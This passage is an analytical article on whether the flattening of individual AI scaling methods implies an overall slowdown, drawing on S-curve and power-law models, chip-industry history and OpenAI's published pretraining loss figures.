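# Stacked S-curves in AI progress: does the flattening of one scaling method mean an overall slowdown?

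## What an S-curve is, and how several can add up to steady growth

Progress in artificial intelligence since 2020 has come from a series of scaling methods. A scaling method, also called a scaling paradigm, is a way of turning more of some input, usually computing power or data, into more capability. Gains from one method often come slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, so a plot of them looks like a stretched letter S and is called an S-curve. People who study AI progress disagree about what happens to overall progress when one of these curves levels off. Some expect it to slow as the methods run out. Others expect the overall trend to continue because a new method has turned up each time so far.

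### Four methods and three measures

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls this training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes less room to store. Scaling up pretraining means using a bigger model, more text, more computing power, or all three.

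Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later: the model tries tasks, something checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that passed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

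Inference compute is the computing used to run a finished model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts at the same question, and the user pays for the extra computing without anyone training a new model. An agent goes further by working through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, inside a program (the "harness") that passes it the result of each step. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training lets the model get at it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

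Most of the debate over whether any of this has flattened relies on pretraining loss, a capability index and the time horizon, which measure quite different things.

Pretraining loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a 50% chance adds 0.69 and one given a 90% chance adds only 0.11. The average over the whole text is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect anything that happens afterwards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes that complaint in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and adds that scores depend on the test text and how it is split into tokens, which makes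 numbers from two companies hard to compare. So although loss is useful for tracking one method, it is a poor measure of overall progress.

A capability index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores on it rise. It then found the values that best fit the scores of around 200 models on around 40 benchmarks. This method can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The main example of a capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores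 162, with a 90% interval of roughly 159 to 166.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure on METR's 228 software tasks. Engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks where this did not work, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times. METR fits a falling curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For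 GPT-4 it was about 4 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### The logistic curve and the power law

The standard S-curve is the logistic function, also called a sigmoid:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

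Here y is performance at time t, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The steepness k determines how quickly performance rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k, or 2.2 years if k is 2 per year. The curve is steepest at the inflection point m, where performance is half the ceiling and rises at a rate of kL/4. Yearly gains grow until m and shrink afterward. Well past m, the curve reaches saturation, where more time or input brings little further gain.

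Why this shape should come up so often is easier to see from the growth rule behind it, which *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) sets out:

rate of growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is roughly exponential, so the more there is, the faster it grows. As y nears the ceiling L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a halt. Bacteria in a dish and epidemics grow roughly this way, and historians of technology have found the same pattern in the spread of canals, railways and airlines. Because the early part of the curve is almost purely exponential, it contains very little information about how high the ceiling is.

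The logistic is one S-curve among several. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, names the Gompertz curve as the main alternative. The Gompertz curve is lopsided, and is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling instead of the logistic's 50%. So even a forecaster who knew that a technology had just passed its inflection point could not say whether half the climb remained or nearly two thirds without assuming one of the two curves.

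A power law is a different kind of flattening, and people often mistake it for an S-curve. It relates error to input rather than performance to time:

E = a × x^(−b)

In the power law E = ax^(−b), E is the error, x is the input, such as computing, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.1, every tenfold increase in the input cuts the error by about 21%, from 1.00 to 0.79, then to 0.63, then to 0.50. Each equal percentage cut requires multiplying the input by the same factor, so the amount of input that must be added climbs steeply. Halving the error takes about a thousand times the input, and halving it again takes another factor of a thousand. Researchers have found that pretraining loss follows such power laws, which they call scaling laws, and developers use small training runs to predict the results of large ones.

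On a plot with ordinary axes, a power law looks as though it is flattening from the very beginning. It has no inflection point, so it doesn't show a moment when the method passed its peak. With both axes logarithmic, the same curve is a straight line.

Under a power law, how fast the error falls over time depends on how fast the input grows. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cited an estimate that the computing behind the largest training runs had grown 4.5-fold a year, and guessed that 3.5-fold was more likely from then on. With b at 0.1, growth of 4.5-fold cuts the error by 14% a year and growth of 3.5-fold by 12%, a difference that would be hard to notice from the error alone. If the input stopped growing, the error would stop falling at once, even though the power law still held.

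Algorithmic progress acts like extra input, because better training methods reach the same capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A plot of capability against date combines this effect with the growth of computing, so either one can hide a slowdown in the other.

### How saturating curves add up to a steady climb

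To see how several S-curves add up, suppose that each scaling method in a series follows a logistic curve and adds a total of 10 points to some measure of capability. Each curve has a steepness k of 2 per year, so its growth peaks at 5 points a year, and the curves' midpoints are two years apart.

Each curve contributes 5 points a year at its midpoint. The (nearly finished) curve before it and the (barely begun) curve after it add about 0.35 each, so the total slope is about 5.7. Midway between two midpoints, the two nearest curves contribute 2.1 each and more distant ones add a little, for a total of about 4.3. The slope therefore varies between 4.3 and 5.7 points a year and averages 5, or 10 points every two years. On a noisy plot, the total would look like a straight line, even though every curve in the stack saturates and an observer could point to a method that has just flattened at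 almost any time.

If one successor arrives a year late, its midpoint comes three years after the previous one. Midway through that gap, the slope falls to about 1.8 points a year, and it stays below half its usual value for about a year. If all later methods are also a year late, the slope returns to its old range, but the total stays 5 points below where it would have been. If the next method instead arrives on its original schedule, the two curves rise almost together, the slope briefly reaches about 8 points a year, and the total catches up.

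The size of each new method's gain matters as much as its timing. If every method arrives on schedule but adds 20% less than the one before (10 points, then 8, then 6.4), the total can never pass 50, however many methods arrive. The individual curves flatten in the same way in all of these cases, so differences in the total come from the size and timing of the successors.

The idea that several S-curves can add up to steady growth is much older than its use for AI. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that researchers have described components and single product generations with S-curves, while the performance of whole technologies tends to grow exponentially over long periods. Computer chips are the usual precedent. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) treats AI development as a multi-logistic growth process, made up of several S-shaped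 waves.

Growth from stacked S-curves can also stop. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). By his account, three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each improved up to a limit and then gave way to something better. The last, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor, and the record has stood since.

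Simple addition is a crude model of AI progress because the methods build on each other. RL on a better pretrained model may achieve more than the same RL on a worse one, in which case the gains multiply. Gains that multiply can still be added on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, two methods that each multiply some ability by ten add equal amounts on that scale.

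Equal steps on a logarithmic measure are equal multiples of the quantity being measured, so "steady" growth on such a measure is exponential growth in the quantity. A time horizon that doubles every seven months climbs steadily on METR's logarithmic axis, and it goes from 110 minutes to about six hours in a year. If the 10 points in the example above stood for a tenfold increase in some quantity, the on-time stack would multiply that quantity by about 3.2 each year. Even at the slowest point of the gap left by the late successor, the quantity would still be growing at a rate of about 50% a year. People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether progress "slowed" during the gap.

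Equal increases on a measure also may not reflect equal gains in capability. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data, they found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The capability index (ECI) can draw on many more tests, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its points correspond to nothing outside the index. Nobody knows whether a straight line on the ECI means that the underlying growth is linear, exponential or something else.

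### Why a plotted curve goes flat

A line on a chart may level off because returns have fallen. The developer keeps adding input, but each addition brings a smaller gain, as in the upper part of a logistic curve or, less abruptly, all along a power law. This is called saturation, and it is what most people mean when they say a method has "hit a wall".

A stall looks the same as saturation on a plot of results against time. In a stall, the input has stopped growing, perhaps because money, chips or data ran short. More input would still improve the results, whereas a saturated method needs a successor. Telling the two apart requires plotting results against the input instead of the date, which public data often do not allow. When OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models by date in November 2026, Raschka welcomed the figures and then asked for the same chart with training compute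 on the horizontal axis.

It can be hard to tell a stall from low returns, as with pretraining in early 2025. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed reports that the latest large pretraining runs had disappointed. In most of those reports, the explanation was a shortage of decent text, which would make it a stall, but Redwood Research thought the public evidence fitted low returns on good text just as well. GPT-4.5, the clearest example of a much larger run, had also probably not had effective RL on top, so its results may have understated how much the pretraining had helped.

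The flattening can also come from the test. A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, and Ho and colleagues model it with the same logistic formula, using capability in place of time. The score depends on how far a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%, one 4 units above scores 98%, and one 6 units above scores 99.8%. The step from 4 to 6 is as large an improvement in the model as the step from 0 to 2, but it adds less than two percentage points. If capability rises in a straight line, the score on every benchmark it passes through will still trace an S-curve. A flat score near a benchmark's maximum is therefore very weak evidence about AI progress, and a capability index needs a supply of hard tests to stay useful.

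When a test suite runs out of hard tasks, time-horizon estimates become noisy before they level off. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the task suite was nearly saturated and contained few very long tasks, so it could barely separate the best models. METR released an updated plot in November 2026. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder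 to measure.

### The slowdown argument and the succession argument

The case for expecting a slowdown needs three premises.

1. Every scaling method saturates.
2. The methods behind recent progress have saturated or soon will.
3. No successor of similar size will arrive in time to replace them.
4. Therefore overall progress will slow.

Much popular discussion offers only the first premise, as the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander accepts the slogan but objects that it gives no date. Growth can stay exponential for much longer than sceptics expect, and he cites years of official forecasts that solar power was about to level off while it kept growing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make a more serious attempt in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, because they argue for the second premise from data. They fit an S-curve to METR's time horizons and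 place the inflection point in the past. They also hold that exponential growth could continue only with new breakthroughs, which leaves the third premise open, since breakthroughs may come. The third premise matters most, because in the stacking example the first two are true at nearly every moment and the total still climbs at 5 points a year.

The opposing case accepts that every method saturates and builds on the record since 2020.

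1. Every scaling method saturates.
2. When earlier methods flattened, others took over soon enough to keep the overall trend going.
3. The conditions that produced those successors still hold.
4. Therefore the next successor will probably arrive in time, and the trend will continue.

This argument is inductive, so its conclusion is only probable. Redwood Research offered some support for the second premise in 2025, when it observed that METR's time-horizon trend had stayed surprisingly smooth even though the source of the gains had probably shifted towards RL and longer reasoning. In support of the third, Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a leading company has no reason to gamble on an alternative while the current method still turns computing into results, so alternatives pile up unused. If scaling did hit a wall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies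 try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it left off.

That mechanism would explain why successors seem to appear just when people need them. It does not establish that any of the proposals is big enough, and in Alexander's own airspeed example, the next technology never came because nobody would pay for it. The record is also short, with only three handovers if one counts those from pretraining to RL, then to inference compute, then to agents. Even if each successor had only a 50% chance of appearing, three in a row would happen one time in eight, and these three were hardly independent, since long reasoning and agents both draw on RL.

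The most direct evidence against the slowdown argument would be a method that clearly saturated while an overall measure of progress kept improving at the same rate or faster. Renewed progress from a supposedly exhausted method would also count against the argument, because it would undermine the second premise by suggesting that someone had mistaken a stall or a slow patch for a ceiling. Pretraining may be an example. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

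A long period of much slower growth in an overall measure, after a method had flattened, would be strong evidence against the succession argument. The measure would still need to include unsolved hard questions, and spending on computing and research would have to be still rising. Otherwise, the slowdown might only reflect a test that had become too easy or a stall in spending. Successors that arrived on time but brought smaller gains each time would also count against the argument, though this might be harder to spot because there would be no single gap. A defender of either argument can always ask for more time by saying that the slowdown has not started yet or that the successor is nearly ready. In the stacking example, a single successor arriving one year late leads to about a year of growth at less than half speed, so a few slow months would not count much against the succession argument,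 but three or four slow years would.

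## Computer chips: steady growth after one source of gains ended

For decades, smaller transistors let chipmakers fit more of them on a chip and run them faster. In the mid-2000s, the speed gains largely stopped, ending one of the industry's main sources of improvement, but the number of transistors per chip kept climbing. People often cite chips in support of the succession argument, and some measures do support it, but computing slowed badly by others.

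### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is a forecast of how many transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, will fit in a given area. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that this density would double every year, and in 1975 he changed that to every two years (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*). The forecast does not cover transistor speed.

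The gains in speed came from Dennard scaling, which takes its name from the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The current falls by k, and so does the time the transistor takes to switch. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k². The area also falls by k², which leaves the power per unit of area unchanged:

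(V/k) × (I/k) ÷ (A/k²) = V × I ÷ A

Here V is the voltage, I the current and A the area. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k from one generation of chips to the next. Each generation therefore had twice as many transistors as the last, each running 1.4 times as fast, which gave nearly three times the computing for the same power and roughly the same cost.

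The scheme failed because of leakage. A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through, and the amount depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts raises leakage about tenfold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter, but lowering them to 400 multiplies it by ten thousand. By the early 2000s, leakage was using a noticeable share of a chip's power. Designers almost stopped lowering the threshold, and to keep transistors fast they had to stop lowering the supply voltage as much too. Shrinking still doubled the number of transistors each generation, but for the same power, a new generation offered only about 1.4 times the computing of the last one.

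Designers could not let chips run hotter, because air cooling can remove only about 130 watts of heat and the fastest chips were already close to that limit. Clock rates (the number of steps a processor takes each second) rose by almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003, but by less than 2% a year over the next decade and a half. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, but this method of increasing speed had saturated and now produced much smaller gains.

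### Several cores, then specialised processors

Another source of gains was flattening at about the same time. From 1986 to about 2002, according to Hennessy and Patterson, the main way to improve a processor's design was to have it work on several instructions from one program at once. A modern processor can have up to 60 instructions in progress. About 15 of them are branches, where the program can go one of two ways, and the processor has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, it throws away the work it did after that branch.

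If each guess is right with probability p, all 15 are right with probability p¹⁵. To keep waste down to 10%, p must be 99.3%. At 95%, all 15 guesses are right less than half the time. Few programs are predictable enough to reach 99.3%. On a set of standard tests, an Intel Core i7 wasted 19% of its instructions on average.

Manufacturers responded by putting several simpler processors, called cores, on one chip, because simpler cores use less energy per instruction. The National Research Council cites an analysis of Intel's designs which found that the complex Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 would have been if made with the same manufacturing technology, but used 23 times the power.

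Some researchers had argued for multicore chips since the mid-1990s, but they got little attention while single processors were improving by more than 50% a year. Alexander expects alternatives in AI to go unused for much the same reason.

The drawback of multicore chips is that someone has to divide up the work. Amdahl's law gives the most that a program can gain from n cores if a share s of it has to run in sequence:

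speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

A program that is 5% sequential runs about 15 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, and no number of cores could make it more than 20 times as fast. The gains from adding cores therefore follow their own S-curve for most programs, with a ceiling that depends on the software.

Specialised processors came next. They give up flexibility to do one kind of work well. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, runs neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does 65,536 small multiplications and additions in each clock cycle. On six typical workloads in Google's data centres, it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power. Graphics processors also gain from doing the same operation on many numbers at once. These designs do little to speed up a word processor or a compiler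 (a program that translates code for the machine), so the gains since the break have been very uneven across different kinds of software.

### Growth by different measures

The break is clearest in single-processor speed. Hennessy and Patterson divide its history into five phases, and the last two columns below are calculated from their growth rates.

| Phase | Growth per year | Time to double | Growth over ten years |
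|---|---|---|---|
| Early microprocessors, until 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | 7-fold |
| Simpler instructions, several at once, until about 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 66-fold |
| End of Dennard scaling, first multicore chips | 23% | 3.3 years | 8-fold |
| Amdahl's law limits the gain from more cores | 12% | 6 years | 3-fold |
| The last years before 2018 | 3% | over 20 years | 1.3-fold |

The first trend break in the table is an acceleration in 1986, when the growth rate more than doubled as new designs began to make better use of transistors that were already improving. Extrapolating from the years before 1986 would have greatly underestimated progress in the 1990s, and extrapolating from the 1990s would have overestimated progress in the 2010s by even more. Multicore chips softened the slowdown for a few years but didn't restore the old growth rate.

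Transistor counts slowed much less. They began to fall behind Moore's law around 2000, and Hennessy and Patterson put the gap at about 15-fold by 2018. If all of that gap opened after 2000, density rose about 34-fold in those 18 years instead of the predicted 512-fold. That is still roughly 22% a year, even though the speed of a single processor had almost stopped improving by the end of the period.

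Computing per dollar also kept growing. The 2026 textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* equates the performance of an $800 phone with that of the fastest computer of 2000, which cost over $100 million. That is a 125,000-fold fall in price in about 25 years, or around 60% more computing per dollar each year. This overstates the growth, because even in 2000 supercomputers cost far more per calculation than ordinary PCs. Comparing similar machines would give a lower but still substantial growth rate.

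So chip progress nearly stopped for a company whose software had to run its steps in sequence, even as it continued for one that trained neural networks.

### Kurzweil's five technologies

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case that computing moves smoothly from one technology to the next. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century, which fall into five groups: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one nears its limit, another takes over and overall growth continues. He found that this growth sped up, with a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

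The basic sequence is well established. The National Research Council gives a similar history, from relays to integrated circuits, and says that each change of technology made operations faster and reduced their cost and energy use.

The objection is that Kurzweil chose the series in hindsight. He describes his 49 machines as "famous", and machines tend to become famous by being ahead of their time. Such a list leaves out failed designs and technologies that never replaced an earlier one. He also drew the boundaries between the five technologies after he knew which ones had succeeded, and he chose to measure speed per dollar. Clock rate would have shown much slower growth after 2003.

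Sood, James and colleagues (2012) make a related criticism of Moore's law in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. People have applied the law to nearly anything that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. They write that such a law is "intrinsically flexible and susceptible to hindsight bias" unless its slope is fixed in advance. Some people take Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, and others a doubling every year. Over a decade, the first rate gives about 100-fold growth and the second about 1,000-fold.

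Kurzweil's forecasts are a fairer test because he could not fit them to the outcome. He wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing power would keep growing anyway, which is roughly what happened. He was less accurate about what would replace it, because he thought three-dimensional circuits, such as those made from carbon nanotubes, were the obvious successor. Chipmakers now stack some memory in layers, but most of the gains came from multicore and specialised chips that still use ordinary silicon.

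He was also too optimistic about the pace. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion neural-network calculations per second by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a graphics card that sold for $1,199 that year, could perform about 400 thousand billion low-precision operations per second by Nvidia's specifications, or roughly a fiftieth as many. New sources of gains did arrive, but growth fell well short of the accelerating curve he had extrapolated from the old ones.

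### More researchers for each doubling

A steady trend can also hide a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each achieves. It finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. To keep the doublings coming, the research workforce had to grow by about 7% a year for roughly four decades.

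In this simple model, the trend stayed steady only because research effort rose as fast as its productivity fell. If a research workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s tried to improve today's chips, a doubling that normally takes two years would take about 36 years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. It may well hold for AI research too.

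This weakens the idea that successors arrive automatically. Sood and colleagues note Moore's own suggestion that chipmakers invested heavily because each wanted to reach the performance his law predicted before its competitors did. On that account, the steady trend was partly a target that the industry spent more and more money to meet. It could afford to because customers kept buying more computing as it got cheaper.

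### Airliners, and a test of the S-curve

Progress can stall when customers won't pay for it, as happened with the speed of airliners. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at around 900 km/h, about the same speed as the much newer Boeing 787. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so jets of this type have little to gain from going faster.

The airspeed record stopped because nobody developed the next engine, but airliners did get a successor in Concorde, which carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It seated only about 100 people, burned several times as much fuel per seat as a jumbo jet, and made a sonic boom that restricted it to ocean routes. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Airlines put just 14 Concordes into service, and nothing replaced them when they retired. Most passengers preferred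 a cheaper ticket to a shorter flight, so manufacturers worked on fuel efficiency instead, which kept improving.

Kurzweil's list is suspect because he picked famous cases, and chips and airliners are famous cases too, so a broader sample is better evidence. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on 14 technologies from four markets, including lighting and computer displays. Most did not follow it. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. New technologies also did not always start out behind old ones and overtake them once, as in the standard account. Some pairs crossed several times, and others never crossed.

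Sood and Tellis later gave the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stopped improving for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in the lead. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve during the flat years would have mistaken a long pause for a permanent limit.

In 2012, Sood and colleagues extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets. A model in which performance improves in irregular steps, with waits between them, predicted performance better than steady exponential growth or the usual S-curves. Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. So the smooth growth of chips looks like an exception, and a few flat years in another technology are weak evidence that it has reached its limit.

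## Pretraining: slow gains until 2025, fast gains in 2026

Pretraining, like gas-discharge lamps, went through a flat stretch that many people mistook for a permanent limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply, according to figures the company published in November 2026. By early 2025, during the flat stretch, it was common to read that making pretraining runs bigger no longer worked.

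### Reports that pretraining was ending

OpenAI's GPT models had improved largely by getting bigger. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took around 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3, and many people expected another leap of that kind. In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's largest Claude 3.5 model was late. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that there was no wall.

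These reports relied heavily on unnamed employees and gave no figures for loss or compute, so readers could not tell whether pretraining had stalled or was yielding low returns.

Sutskever gave a reason the following month in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing as chips improve and companies build larger clusters, but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel. His argument implies a stall rather than saturation. He mentioned agents, inference compute and synthetic data (text that models write for use in training) as possible successors.

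A rough calculation shows how far off that limit was. Training takes about 6 operations for each token of text and each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, the computing C is then

C = 6 × N × D = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Ten times the computing therefore requires only about 3.2 times the text. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. By the formula, that is enough text for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates, so a run could be more than a thousand times larger than GPT-4's before it exhausted the stock. Text in general was not yet scarce in 2024,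 though good text on particular subjects may have been.

Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had tried it before its release, estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so anyone who expected an equally large improvement would have been disappointed even if progress had followed a perfectly smooth trend.

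GPT-4.5 was still a clear improvement over earlier models not trained with RL on reasoning. It scored 71% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and Altman warned that the new model would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI withdrew it from its API within five months of its release.

In a recorded discussion that OpenAI released in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said that earlier models had been limited mainly by computing power, but this one had run short of data in some respects. They judged the model more by its loss than by benchmarks. Weights & Biases, a machine learning tools company, explains that they did this because a model that compresses new text slightly better may behave very differently. GPT-4.5's loss was therefore the obvious figure to examine, but OpenAI kept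 it secret for another year and a half.

### The loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models. OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The table gives some of the values, taken from a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a longer article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the loss.

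| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

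Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4's perplexity was e^0.91, or 2.48, so its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between 2.48 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's is e^0.761, or 2.14. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the token that came next.

The increase from 40% to 47% in more than three and a half years is per token, so it compounds over a passage. The two losses differ by 0.149 per token, or 14.9 over 100 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore give a typical 100-token passage of this code about 3 million (e^14.9) times the probability that GPT-4 would.

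The average loss also hides which tokens improved. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and names that appeared a line earlier. Suppose 80% of the tokens are so easy that they add nothing to the loss. The average loss on the other 20% then falls from 4.55 for GPT-4 to 3.8 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the typical probability of getting one of them right doubles from 1.1% to 2.2%. The real mix of easy and hard tokens is surely less tidy, but a small fall in the average can still mean a large improvement on the tokens that models could still learn to predict better.

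The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which users found very large, was a difference in loss of about 0.08. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. Neither comparison establishes a fixed relationship between loss and ability, since GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

### Flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then steep

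As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 was the only real exception in between. Raschka took the figures as support for his view since 2025 that pretraining had not plateaued and had only become boring while RL got the attention, but that is too generous to OpenAI's record before 2026. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, so most of the fall, around 0.115, came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

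Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two straight lines to the data, with a trend break in February 2026, and left out the unreleased internal model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. A gain as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later rate.

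The factor of seven is less certain than the break. METR says other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The sample is also small, and its 13 models do not represent 13 separate attempts at pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 lie within 0.002 of one another, presumably because OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model or very similar ones.

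The slope before 2026 also depends heavily on GPT-3.5, because the largest fall in that period was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The slope from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 was close to zero, so dividing by it gives a huge and meaningless ratio.

### Could the break be a measurement error?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible. The possible causes are a change of tokenizer, the small amount of test text and the use of code as the test.

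A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A larger vocabulary generally contains longer tokens, so the same text becomes fewer tokens, each harder to predict. OpenAI switched to a vocabulary about twice as large with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change.

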